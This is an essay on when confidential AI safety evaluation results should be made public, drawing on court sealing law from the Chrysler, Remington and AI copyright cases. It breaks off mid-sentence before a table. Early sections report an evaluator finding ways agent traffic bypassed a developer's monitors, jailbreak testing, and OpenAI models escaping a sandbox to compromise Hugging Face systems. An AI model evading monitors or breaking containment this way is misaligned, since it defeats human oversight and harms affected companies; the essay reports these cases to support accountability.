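# When Confidential AI Safety Evaluation Results Should Be Disclosed to the Public

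## What outside evaluators find and why the results are confidential

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Many of these developers invite outside organizations to test a model for dangerous abilities or to examine the company's safety practices. These third-party evaluators include nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), specialist firms, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

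Evaluators work with things the public cannot see, such as unreleased models, internal logs and descriptions of safeguards. To get access, they usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them from sharing what they receive without permission. The NDA also gives the developer a say over what the evaluator may later publish, so a company can end up deciding how much the public learns about the risks of its own product. Only some of this secrecy is justified, and the AI industry has few settled rules for deciding which. Courts, drug regulators and software security researchers have dealt with the same problem for much longer.

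### What an evaluation produces

The most familiar product is a capability score. SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk, tests models with its Virology Capabilities Test. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Evaluators often run such tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, because a refusal can hide an ability. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers set capability thresholds in advance. When scores show that a model has crossed one, the developer has to add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

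In other tests, evaluators try to get past the model's safeguards. They look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or staging a request that gets the model to give help it should refuse. An evaluator who finds one has a working method for misusing the model. Two testing groups, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, looked for jailbreaks that would work across many harmful requests in GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on AI companies. The UK institute had deeper access and worked with prototype safeguards and unpublished details of OpenAI's monitoring system.

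Evaluators have recently begun to examine AI companies as well as their models. In March 2026, METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning that the outsider had employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. METR found two flaws that capability testing would not have revealed. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors entirely, and a bug left some agents' calls unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than a day.

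Outside evaluators also investigate incidents. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved.

Evaluators also record the limits of their tests, which readers need to know to weigh the other findings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many evaluators can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot look at its internal workings. With so little time and access, they can easily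 miss a dangerous ability, and a clean result after a few days means much less than one after months. Even on site at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late to catch harm that a model does inside the company during development.

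### Testing before release and after it

Outside testing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, followed the usual terms. In a 2025 indicator on testing before release, the Future of Life Institute listed nine outside groups that had examined the model. They tested early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and launch candidates, and the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. A nondisclosure agreement covered the results from that period.

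An evaluator that wanted to publish its results had to send the text to OpenAI, which could ask it to redact passages before approving publication. METR published its full report this way. OpenAI also included excerpts or summaries in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Evaluators saw the summaries beforehand to check the facts, but OpenAI decided what went into the card. Once GPT-5 was public, any evaluator could test it and publish the results without OpenAI's approval.

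OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with outside evaluators. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval to publish research based on their work. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidentiality and check facts, but the excerpts do not limit it to those reasons for refusing approval or require it to give any reason.

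The contract treats each version of the model separately. A snapshot stays "non-public" if OpenAI has not released that snapshot by the evaluator's planned publication date. An early checkpoint that is never released therefore remains confidential after launch day, as does any behavior an evaluator observed in it. The evaluator can try to reproduce the behavior on the public version, and sometimes that will be enough, but the public version has filters and usage limits that can hide the model's capabilities. Nobody outside the company can reproduce a gap in its internal monitoring.

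How much developers use this power is difficult to judge. METR noted that OpenAI's review of one report had not led METR to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. That is somewhat reassuring, but such notes appear only in published reports, so they can't show whether developers' reviews led evaluators to abandon others.

By July 2026 the terms had barely changed. The Future of Life Institute recorded the same NDA and the same approval rule for GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind said that it published its own high-level summary of outside findings and controlled the final content, while Anthropic let evaluators publish after company review and possible redaction. Some of the secrecy comes from the testers. OpenAI reported that the US and UK government bodies sometimes prefer to keep their full findings internal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers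 typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public. Negotiations over what embedded evaluators can publish are recent. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed its first agreements with four assessors only on November 16, 2026.

### Five grounds for withholding a finding

Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny in the form of audits, in which an independent party checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Yet they accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. Deciding which ones is difficult. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a developer may redact material that is commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but may not redact a finding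 just because it is unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues make much the same distinction. A developer can defend any of those four grounds in public, but it can hardly admit to withholding a finding because it is embarrassing.

Trade secrecy protects a company and its investors. Under US federal law, and very similar European Union law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because it is not generally known and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The "reasonable steps" test gives a company a reason to insist on an NDA even with an evaluator it trusts, since sharing a secret without one could forfeit the protection. A training method fits the definition easily, but a failed safety test fits it less well because a rival gains little from knowing that someone else's model misbehaved. A developer might still argue that the result reveals how capable an unreleased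 model is.

Secrecy about security hazards, by contrast, protects people outside the company. Publishing a working jailbreak gives attackers a tool that could harm users or other people. The danger often fades once the developer fixes the flaw, so this is a better argument for delaying publication than for permanent secrecy. Knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon is an exception. Developers' claims are also hardest for outsiders to check in this area, and the Future of Life Institute warns that companies may cite such hazards to limit transparency.

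Legal privilege lets a client withhold its communications with its lawyers from opponents in court. The privilege belongs to the company, but courts uphold it because they think everyone benefits when clients can speak frankly to counsel. Sharing documents with an evaluator can create legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's forensic report on a data breach. A developer aware of that case may hesitate to show an evaluator its board minutes or incident reports.

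Confidentiality can also protect third parties. Agent logs can contain personal data or a customer's code, and any account of the Hugging Face incident has to discuss Hugging Face's systems. Since secrecy in these cases protects the customer or the victim, it seems that they should be the ones to waive it, and that a developer should not be able to cite a victim's confidentiality to withhold facts the victim would rather see published.

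Keeping a result confidential to avoid embarrassment protects only the company and its managers. A developer that has publicly vouched for a monitoring system will want to keep quiet an evaluator's finding that the system missed unauthorized activity by an agent. It has a reasonable argument for doing so. While evaluations remain voluntary, companies that agree to them take a reputational risk that other companies avoid, and a few bad headlines could discourage everyone from taking part. Charnock and colleagues take this argument seriously but conclude that developers will largely have to bear the risk, because evaluations are meant to uncover problems. The argument is also much weaker where the law requires scrutiny. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, with a redacted copy of each report for the public.

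In practice, the reasons for confidentiality overlap. The flaw that let agent traffic slip past Anthropic's monitors was a security hazard until someone fixed it. Describing it fully would have revealed something about proprietary infrastructure, and news of the flaw was surely unwelcome. If Anthropic had kept it secret, an outsider could not have told which of these was the real motive.

### Who could receive a finding, and in how much detail

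Evaluators can report a finding without publishing it. They normally tell the developer's staff first, because the staff can fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators also report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases go to a government agency. METR, in its public account of its work at Anthropic, mentions no such formal route for cases where the company declined to act. Google DeepMind has told the Future of Life Institute that it aims to inform the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

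The case for secrecy depends on who receives the results. A board already oversees the company's trade secrets, and a regulator does not compete with the company. Brundage and colleagues accordingly suggest full reports for boards, executives and some regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Other developers are a harder case because they could make the best use of a warning about a flaw that their own systems share, but they are also the people to whom a company least wants to show its methods.

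For the public, Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the public learns | A gain | A cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | Developers are more willing to host a review | The developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems |
| A statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Reviews no longer happen wholly out of sight | Readers may mistake the fact of a review for a clean bill of health |
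| A summary | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can judge how much confidence the findings deserve | Readers cannot check the evidence behind the conclusions |
| A detailed report | All of that, plus methods, evidence and open questions | Outsiders can tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones | The risk of exposing vulnerabilities or proprietary details grows |

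They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The evaluator would keep editorial control, the power to decide the report's content, emphasis and conclusions, and would state whether any redaction affects those conclusions. The level of disclosure that a contract promises can still mislead, because some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings altogether, leaving only a statement that somebody carried out a review.

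So the rules behind a publication matter as much as its length. Five questions bring them out, and they apply to a sealed court file or a drug trial report as readily as to an AI evaluation. For tests of GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI's published contract excerpts suggest these answers:

1. Who decides what stays secret? OpenAI did.
2. On what grounds may they withhold information? OpenAI named confidentiality and accuracy as its concerns, but the contract defined confidential information so broadly that it took in the evaluator's own results.
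3. Who has to justify the secrecy? The evaluator had to ask for permission, and nothing in the excerpts required OpenAI to explain a refusal.
4. Can readers see that something is missing? Only if the evaluator or OpenAI chose to tell them.
5. Does the secrecy end, and can anyone challenge it? One excerpt sets a limit of two years, with no fixed end for trade secrets, and none of the excerpts gives the evaluator a way to appeal.

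## How courts decide whether a company's secrets stay sealed

OpenAI's testing contracts require evaluators to get the company's permission to publish, but in an American court, a company that wants to keep all or part of a filed document from the public needs a sealing order from a judge and has to give reasons for it. Since 2025, judges have ruled on sealing requests from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The documents often contained the kinds of information that developers want evaluators to keep confidential, such as details of training data, usage figures and internal messages.

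### Why court records are normally open

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nixon v. Warner Communications, Inc.* (1978), concerned the Watergate tapes. At the 1974 trial of several of President Nixon's former advisers, prosecutors played the jury some 22 hours of his recorded conversations. Reporters received transcripts, but broadcasters wanted copies of the tapes to air and sell. The Court recognized a general right to inspect and copy court records. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that, unlike in England, this right generally does not depend on owning the document or needing it as evidence in a lawsuit, and that wanting to keep an eye on public agencies can be reason enough.

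The right has limits, and Powell noted that courts had refused access to people who would use court files to gratify private spite, spread libel or obtain business information that could harm a company's competitive standing. He left the decision largely to the trial judge. The broadcasters lost mainly because Congress had already passed a law for releasing Nixon's recordings, and the Court considered that alternative decisive.

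This right of access comes from the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. The broadcasters also relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. The justices rejected that argument because the press had no greater right to information about a trial than anyone else, and the public had already learned what was on the tapes. Two years later, in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia*, the Supreme Court recognized a First Amendment right to attend criminal trials, and some lower courts have since extended it to records in civil cases.

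The two rights differ in how much a company has to show. Under the common law, a judge weighs the company's reasons for secrecy against the public's interest in access. The First Amendment test is stricter. *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure Governing the Sealing of Judicial Records* (Engstrom, 2026) quotes the version used by the Fourth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. Under that version, a court can seal a record only if secrecy serves a compelling interest, openness is substantially likely to harm that interest, and no alternative to sealing can adequately protect it. Courts don't all agree on which civil records the constitutional right covers, so they decide many disputes over company documents under the common law.

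### Documents the parties only show each other

Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other in a process called discovery. A carmaker may have to hand over engineering reports, or an AI developer its researchers' messages. Most of this material never reaches the judge, and the public has no presumed right to see it.

A judge can limit what the parties do with information exchanged in discovery by issuing a protective order, which works much like an NDA except that a court enforces it. The company only has to show "good cause". Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that can mean protecting someone from annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense, or protecting trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. Often the two sides agree on an order that lets each of them mark its own documents "confidential", and the judge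 never looks at most of them.

The standard is higher when someone files one of those documents to support an argument about the case. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), a police detective's lawsuit against the city, the Ninth Circuit held that whoever wants such a record sealed needs "compelling reasons". The judge must identify facts, not guesswork, that support sealing and weigh them against the public's interest. An earlier protective order is not enough to justify sealing, nor is the prospect of embarrassment or further lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit covers California and other western states, so its rules apply to most of the lawsuits against AI developers discussed here.

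The public has a presumptive right to see filed documents because the judge may rely on them. Federal judges are independent, and the public can hold them to account only if it can see what they based their decisions on. The presumption therefore exists mainly to let people check the courts, and only indirectly to let them check companies. A memo about a dangerous product can stay private for years if the two sides exchange it in discovery but don't file it, even if the public would want to read it.

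### The Chrysler documents

It isn't always obvious which standard applies to a filed document. In 2013, car owners sued Chrysler over an allegedly defective part. According to Public Justice, a legal nonprofit that later represented a group seeking documents from the case, the defect was in the power system and could cause a vehicle to stop. The two sides agreed on a protective order. The next year, the owners asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order issued before the final judgment, to make Chrysler warn its customers. Both sides attached confidential documents, which the district judge sealed. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, then asked to join the case and have the documents unsealed.

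The judge refused. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had applied the good cause standard to documents attached to "nondispositive" motions, which are requests that do not finally decide anything. The judge thought the request for a warning was nondispositive.

Writing for a two-to-one majority in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group, LLC*, Owens (2016) rejected that approach on appeal. A company needs compelling reasons to keep documents sealed if the motion they are attached to is "more than tangentially related to the merits", meaning that it has a real connection to the claims in the lawsuit. Owens observed that most of what happens in a lawsuit could not end the case, so Chrysler's rule would hide much of the courts' work. Oddly, under that rule, documents attached to a request to punish misconduct by dismissing the case would be open to the public, while the same documents could stay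 sealed if the request were for a slightly lighter punishment.

The owners were suing partly to make Chrysler disclose the alleged defect, so their request for a warning clearly related to the merits of the case. Chrysler argued that the public had no right to the documents because the owners had lost the motion. Owens disagreed, since the public has as much interest in understanding why a judge refused a request as why a judge granted it.

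Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented, arguing that the majority had replaced the clear rule set by earlier cases with a vague phrase from those cases' reasoning. She also objected that Chrysler had relied on a protective order when it handed over its documents, and the other side could now weaken that protection by attaching them to a motion. Owens replied that district judges had already disagreed about the rule, so Chrysler could not have been sure of it, and that judges can punish lawyers who file motions for an improper purpose. Judge William Sessions, who joined the majority, thought Chrysler should lose even under Ikuta's rule, because a warning to customers can't be taken back and granting the motion would therefore have finally decided that part of the case.

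Ikuta's concern is serious and also applies to AI evaluations. A developer may share less with an evaluator if it can't predict what will become public. But under her rule, secrecy would have depended on the type of motion, even when the documents were central to the dispute.

The majority sent the case back for the district judge to apply the stricter standard, rather than unsealing the documents itself. The dispute returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2018) more than two years later, a long time for people driving the cars to wait for information about a possible defect.

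### What a company has to prove

In the Second Circuit, which includes New York, the presumption of public access is strong for documents that help a judge determine the parties' rights, weaker for documents that play a smaller role, and absent for those that the parties only exchange in discovery. In *Lugosch v. Pyramid Co. of Onondaga* (2006), newspapers sought documents filed with a request for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a case without a trial. The appeals court held that the presumption applied as soon as the parties filed the documents, before the judge ruled on the request. To seal them, the judge would have to make specific findings and keep the seal as narrow as possible.

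Most other circuits set similar requirements, according to Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who wants a single national rule. The main exception is the Eleventh Circuit, in the Southeast, which applies something close to good cause to at least some court records. Engstrom's research suggests that trial judges often ignore these standards.

In *Shane Group v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan* (2016), a lawsuit about hospital prices, the Sixth Circuit said that before sealing a record, a judge must explain why the reasons for secrecy are compelling, why the reasons for access are weaker, and why the seal is no broader than necessary. The judge must therefore go through the file document by document. If one paragraph of a report contains a trade secret, the judge should normally let the company redact only that paragraph.

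The Third Circuit applied similar rules to drug safety in the *Avandia* litigation (2019). Health plans had accused GlaxoSmithKline of concealing the heart risks of Avandia, its diabetes drug. The trial judge had kept documents sealed under the looser test for protective orders, and the appeals court reversed. To keep documents sealed, a company has to show that publication would cause a clearly defined and serious injury, and the judge has to make specific findings about the effects. Damage to the company's public image alone is not enough. Dario Amodei follows the same principle in proposing that AI developers should not be able to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable.

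A company's duty to justify secrecy is less clear in practice than these cases suggest. In its *Commentary on the Need for Guidance and Uniformity in Filing ESI and Records Under Seal* (2022), the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, wrote that many local rules require whoever files a document to ask for the seal, even if the document came from an opponent and the filer thinks the public should see it. The resulting requests tend to be perfunctory. The institute recommends that the party that marked the document confidential should have to defend the secrecy, because that party knows what the supposed harm is.

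How long a seal lasts also depends on the court. In the Northern District of Texas, a seal on paper documents lapses 60 days after the case ends unless a party asks to keep it. In the Western District, it lasts until a judge orders otherwise. Outsiders can challenge a seal, as the Center for Auto Safety did, and if the judge refuses, they can appeal without waiting for the lawsuit to finish.

### When trade secrets win

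Companies sometimes meet the higher standard. In *Apple v. Samsung* (2013), a smartphone patent case, the trial judge had refused to seal detailed cost and profit figures for individual products. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, applied the Ninth Circuit's law and reversed. It reasoned that competitors and suppliers could use the figures against the companies, and that the public did not need them to understand the verdict because the jury had never seen them. The court recognized that many people were interested in the case, but did not accept that this gave them a legitimate interest in every number in the file.

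A judge has to ask how much a competitor would gain from the information and how much an ordinary reader needs it to follow the case. The *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, applied this approach line by line in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic over its use of books. Early in the case, both sides had asked to seal so much that the judge rejected every pending request, then let them try again.

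Under that district's rules, a company must list every passage it wants to redact. For each one, it has to identify a legitimate interest, describe the injury that publication would cause and explain why a smaller redaction would not be enough. For briefs, the judge gets a full copy with the proposed redactions highlighted, and the party files a redacted version as well. Readers can therefore see where something is missing, which they often can't do with an AI evaluation. The rulings on Anthropic's requests included these:

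| Information | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The total amount of text used for training | Open | The scale mattered to the case, and the figure was out of date |
| Old computing costs and user numbers | Open | They gave useful context and were out of date |
| A detailed breakdown of the training text | Sealed | It revealed more about Anthropic's methods and mattered less to the case |
| A chart of the sources used to train Claude 1 | Partly open | Readers needed to see how much came from books and academic work, but not the other labels |
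| The number of books Anthropic planned to scan | Partly open | The rough scale mattered, but the exact number did not |
| How much Anthropic might spend on books in future | Sealed | A forward-looking figure was less likely to be out of date |
| An employee's remark that books were better than web text | Open | It was central to the dispute, and the harm was unclear |

The age of the information made a large difference. Anthropic wanted to redact much of a strategy memo that was more than two years old, but the court unsealed several passages, noting that the AI industry "touts itself as flying at warp speed". The court also recognized that even an outdated breakdown of training data might help a competitor by revealing what Anthropic had tried and abandoned. A developer could make the same argument about a safety technique that failed an outside test, though it would support hiding the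 technique's details more than hiding the fact that it failed.

The court also compared what Anthropic said in court with what its staff had said at work. One employee had written that there might be nothing "actionable" in a note about book data, then swore in the lawsuit that the note was sensitive. The court gave the later statement little weight and refused to seal any of the note. Judges can make this check because they see the unredacted document, while readers of a redacted evaluation report have to trust the developer's claim that the hidden parts are sensitive.

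A company can keep much more secret when the lower standard applies. In *Sealing Order Relating to Discovery Disputes*, Magistrate Judge Van Keulen (2025) required only good cause to seal Anthropic's usage figures in a separate lawsuit by music publishers, because the parties had filed the figures as part of an argument over discovery. The publishers said that the figures were 13 or 19 months old and no longer sensitive. Van Keulen sealed most of them anyway, because they might help competitors work out Anthropic's market share. A New York court had earlier sealed some of OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT use for similar reasons. But in the authors' case, the court decided in January 2026 to make old user numbers public because they gave useful context for a central argument. Whether a number becomes public can therefore depend on the argument it is used to support.

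Even under the lower standard, van Keulen denied some of Anthropic's sealing requests. She refused to seal some usage figures because Anthropic had already published isolated figures comparable to them. She also refused to seal anonymous excerpts from users' conversations with Claude. She sealed the identities of two training datasets, but did not decide whether Anthropic could have kept them secret under the compelling reasons standard.

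### Bad publicity and public safety

A request that looks like an attempt to avoid embarrassment can annoy a judge enough to put the company's other redactions at risk. In another lawsuit by authors over AI training, Meta asked to redact large parts of several briefs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025) called the request "preposterous". Judge Vince Chhabria quoted a Meta employee who had worried that media coverage of the company's use of LibGen, an online library of pirated books, could weaken its position in talks with regulators. Chhabria concluded that Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity, not protect itself from competitors. He gave the parties until the end of the day to file the briefs without redactions, except possibly for one document title, and warned that he would unseal everything if Meta made another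 unreasonably broad request.

The next day, Hixson (2025), in *Order re Request for Redactions*, told Meta to reconsider its proposed redactions to one of the court's rulings. Two months later, Chhabria ordered both sides to meet after filing each major brief and produce a less redacted version. He cited the public interest in the case (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Chhabria tells parties in Kadrey v. Meta to not over-seal briefs*, 2025). In April, Chhabria (2025) rejected another group of redactions but allowed the names of certain entities to stay hidden.

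Personal information can get similar protection. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied most of one set of sealing requests and allowed Musk to redact only one sentence. But it let Microsoft seal parts of an expert witness's testimony in connection with a dispute over whether lawyers could ask about the witness's family litigation. This resembles the old rule against using court files to expose the details of a divorce. The order barely explains either decision, so it offers little guidance for other cases.

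The AI rulings so far have mostly concerned copyright and business disputes, where publication would not have warned anyone of a physical danger. American courts weigh safety in favor of disclosure, but they generally have no rule that a trade secret must become public because it concerns a hazard. *Shane Group* held that a company has to show more to keep records sealed when the public has a greater interest in the lawsuit's subject. The Third Circuit also tells judges to consider public health and safety when deciding on protective orders, so safety can matter even before anyone files a document.

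In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the Fourth Circuit held that a company's wish to protect its reputation could not override the First Amendment right of access to court records. The company had sued a federal safety agency to keep a report linking its product to an infant's death out of a public database. The trial judge agreed that the report was misleading and let the company litigate under a false name with much of the file sealed. Consumer groups appealed, and the Fourth Circuit ordered the file opened even though the company had won its argument about the report.

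A company doesn't have to publish everything about a dangerous product. A judge could unseal a test result showing that a part fails while keeping the process for making the part sealed. The decision is harder when readers can't understand the danger without also learning the secret. The judge then has to decide whether the public's interest in knowing about the danger outweighs the company's interest in secrecy.

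### The Ontario ruling on OpenAI

Canadian courts use a different test, which comes from *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021). An Ontario judge applied it to OpenAI in August 2025. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, a journalist and the *Toronto Star* wanted to see the estate files of a couple who police said had been murdered. The estate wanted the files sealed to protect the privacy and safety of the people concerned, but it lost.

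Anyone seeking a sealing order in Canada must show that openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest, that no reasonable alternative would prevent the risk, and that the benefits of sealing outweigh the harm. Under the first requirement, which is unusual by American standards, a company must explain why confidentiality would benefit the public and not only its own commercial interest.

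In *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc.* (Kimmel, 2025), Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI argued that the Ontario court had no power to hear the case, and wanted to support this with evidence about where and how it did business. It asked the court to seal some of that evidence, namely a detailed corporate chart and selected passages from affidavits and witness examinations. The passages covered OpenAI's methods for collecting web pages, its data storage and deletion practices, the location of its computing clusters, and differences in how it trained various GPT models.

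The publishers did not strongly oppose the request, but they asked the judge to check the evidence. Journalists from two of the news organizations opposed it. They pointed out that companies routinely file corporate charts in court. They also objected that OpenAI had justified hiding many kinds of technical information with much the same general statement that competitors could use the information to improve their own systems. The material included no source code or technical manuals, which courts more readily treat as secret.

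Kimmel granted the order in full. The judge found that the public has an interest in fair competition and in letting companies defend themselves without giving their competitors an undeserved advantage. OpenAI's fears were partly speculative, since they depended on what competitors might do, but a member of its legal staff had explained them in sworn statements that nobody challenged through cross-examination. The corporate chart contained details about locations and investors that were missing from a simpler chart that was already public. Kimmel did not think OpenAI had to explain exactly how a competitor would exploit each passage, because the explanation might reveal the secrets.

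That reasoning makes the first part of the Canadian test easier to meet than it sounds, because almost any company with competitors could describe its commercial interest as a public interest in fair competition. The judge also asked for less detail than the California court required when Anthropic wanted to redact its documents, although the lack of opposing evidence may explain some of the difference.

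The balance between benefits and harm depended heavily on what OpenAI wanted to hide. Kimmel saw no sign that the general public cared about these details and thought that publishing them would add little to people's understanding of the case. The publishers' representatives and lawyers could still read them, and the hearing would remain largely open. A record about risks to the public would have been harder to seal on those grounds. Kimmel also limited the order to the dispute over the court's power to hear the case and left the question of whether the seal should continue for a separate discussion later.

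The order soon affected Michael Jackson, who had taken no part in that dispute but was the plaintiff in a proposed class action against OpenAI in British Columbia. His lawyers obtained a copy of the public court file in September 2025. It included an expert's report with an unredacted paragraph that repeated information Kimmel had decided to seal, and the judge did not sign the formal sealing order until December. When Jackson's lawyers tried to show the report to the British Columbia court, OpenAI objected and had the Ontario order amended to cover that paragraph.

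In *Jackson v. OpenAI, Inc.*, Jackson asked the Ontario court whether he could still use a confidential paragraph that his lawyers had lawfully obtained from a public file. Kimmel (2026) ruled that he could not, despite finding that OpenAI was to blame for the oversight and that Jackson's lawyers had acted properly. Jackson had not yet relied on the information, so the court could restore its confidentiality, and the order now bound anyone who knew about it.

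## What judges do with sealing requests in practice

In October 2000, nine-year-old Gus Barber was on a hunting trip in Montana with his parents when his mother, Barbara, started to unload the family's Remington Model 700, a popular bolt-action rifle. On older versions of the gun, the owner had to switch off the safety before removing the cartridge. When she switched it off, the rifle fired through a horse trailer and killed Gus, who had just moved behind it. She has always said she did not touch the trigger.

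A federal court in Montana already had a file about a very similar accident. In 1988, a 13-year-old had released the safety on his family's Model 700, and the shot hit his brother, Brent Aleksich, in both legs. The family sued Remington in 1991. Under appeals courts' rules, most of that file should have been public, but it stayed closed until 2012.

### The Remington file

Gus's father spent the next decade collecting company records and court papers about the rifle. In *Declaration of Richard Barber in Support of His Motion to Intervene*, Barber (2011) blamed a loose part in the trigger mechanism called a connector. He said that if dirt or a metal burr stops the connector from returning to its place, the rifle can fire when someone releases the safety or moves the bolt. He also said that Remington's engineers had recorded such failures in rifles that customers sent back, and had attributed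 them to the connector. Remington maintained in public that the Model 700 had never had a defect.

The Aleksich family received much of the evidence late. A few weeks before the trial, Remington told their lawyers that it had found eight to twelve boxes of documents they had requested at least three years earlier. The family asked the judge to punish the company. In March 1995 the two sides settled, and the family agreed to withdraw its request for punishment. Judge Hatfield then dismissed the case and sealed the whole file.

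Hatfield changed his mind within months. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Partially Granting Barber's Motion to Unseal* (2012), Remington had asked him to punish the family's lawyer for giving other people a copy of the request for sanctions. Hatfield refused, and in December 1995 he lifted the seal on everything except a small group of documents. That group included the order lifting the seal, so outsiders couldn't know that the rest of the file was supposed to be open, and it stayed closed for another 16 years. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues' *[Sealed Document]* (2026), a study of sealing in the federal courts, reports Barber's recollection that the court listed the case as "Sealed v. Sealed".

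Barber told the researchers, "Had there not been secrecy, Gus might be alive." That is possible, but nobody can prove it. *Business Week* had reported in 1994 on a long list of lawsuits over the Model 700, so the accusations were already public. The seal also didn't keep everything secret. Barber obtained several volumes of the Aleksich papers through another lawsuit, and from 2001 a court clerk let him read some of the filings. But the public lacked easy access to the company's own records, which would have been much harder to dismiss than customers' complaints. To save Gus, a journalist, regulator or lawyer would have had to find those records and warn hunters before October 2000. There was more time to prevent later accidents. By 2011, Barber knew of roughly 42 deaths and injuries since his son's death that had led to lawsuits against Remington.

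In 2011 Barber asked to join the old Aleksich case to have it unsealed. Judge Cebull let him join in February 2012 and, on his own initiative, unsealed most of the file because he found no reason to seal all of it. Public Justice, which represented Barber, wrote in *Federal Court Unseals Remington Rifle Court Documents* (2012) that the file had stayed closed so long because of a procedural mistake. Remington argued that releasing the last 18 sealed documents would undermine the settlement and discourage other people from settling. Cebull noted that nearly all of them dated from months after the settlement and that many were routine requests, such as for more time. He released everything except the settlement agreement and the amount paid.

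Meanwhile, other courts continued to seal the same kind of evidence. In an Arizona lawsuit, injured plaintiffs filed exhibits about the rifle in February 2012, some of them stamped "Aleksich". Eleven days later, Remington persuaded the judge to seal them, according to *Brief in Support of Richard Barber's Motion to Unseal Aleksich Court Filings* (Rossbach, Radon and colleagues, 2012). Cebull opened most of the Montana file less than a week after that.

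The larger collection of company records came out only after a judge refused a broad protective order that Remington and the plaintiffs in a class action, *Pollard*, had jointly requested in December 2014. The judge cited the public's strong interest in learning about the alleged danger. Barber then announced that he would ask the court to release the documents covered by earlier protective orders. Remington agreed to disclose them, and in 2016 Public Justice put more than a million pages online, as Jaffe (2016) described on a product liability blog. By then Remington had also agreed to replace the triggers in millions of rifles, according to KGVO's *Montana Dad Relieved by Rifle Agreement* (2014). Years of lawsuits and news coverage had also put pressure on the company, so it's hard to say how much the opening of the Aleksich file contributed.

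### A study of two million cases

Defenders of the current system have long said that judges seal records sparingly and only after careful review. Until recently, critics could reply mostly with anecdotes, and one badly handled file doesn't show how judges usually behave. Engstrom and colleagues measured what judges do by studying more than two million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2011. They used a Thomson Reuters database of court dockets, the running lists of everything filed and decided in a case.

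The researchers pulled out every docket entry containing a word that began with "seal". Then they read a random sample of 2,500 and recorded whether each was a request, an objection, a ruling or something else. They used most of these labeled entries to train software to classify the rest, and kept some back to test its accuracy. Because a docket entry rarely explains a judge's thinking, they also read more than 600 sealing orders and noted whether each one cited a legal standard, applied it to the facts and made any specific finding.

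About 3% of all the cases had at least one sealed document, but many lawsuits end before anyone files much. Among cases that reached summary judgment, about 10% had at least one. The table shows what happened when someone asked for a seal.

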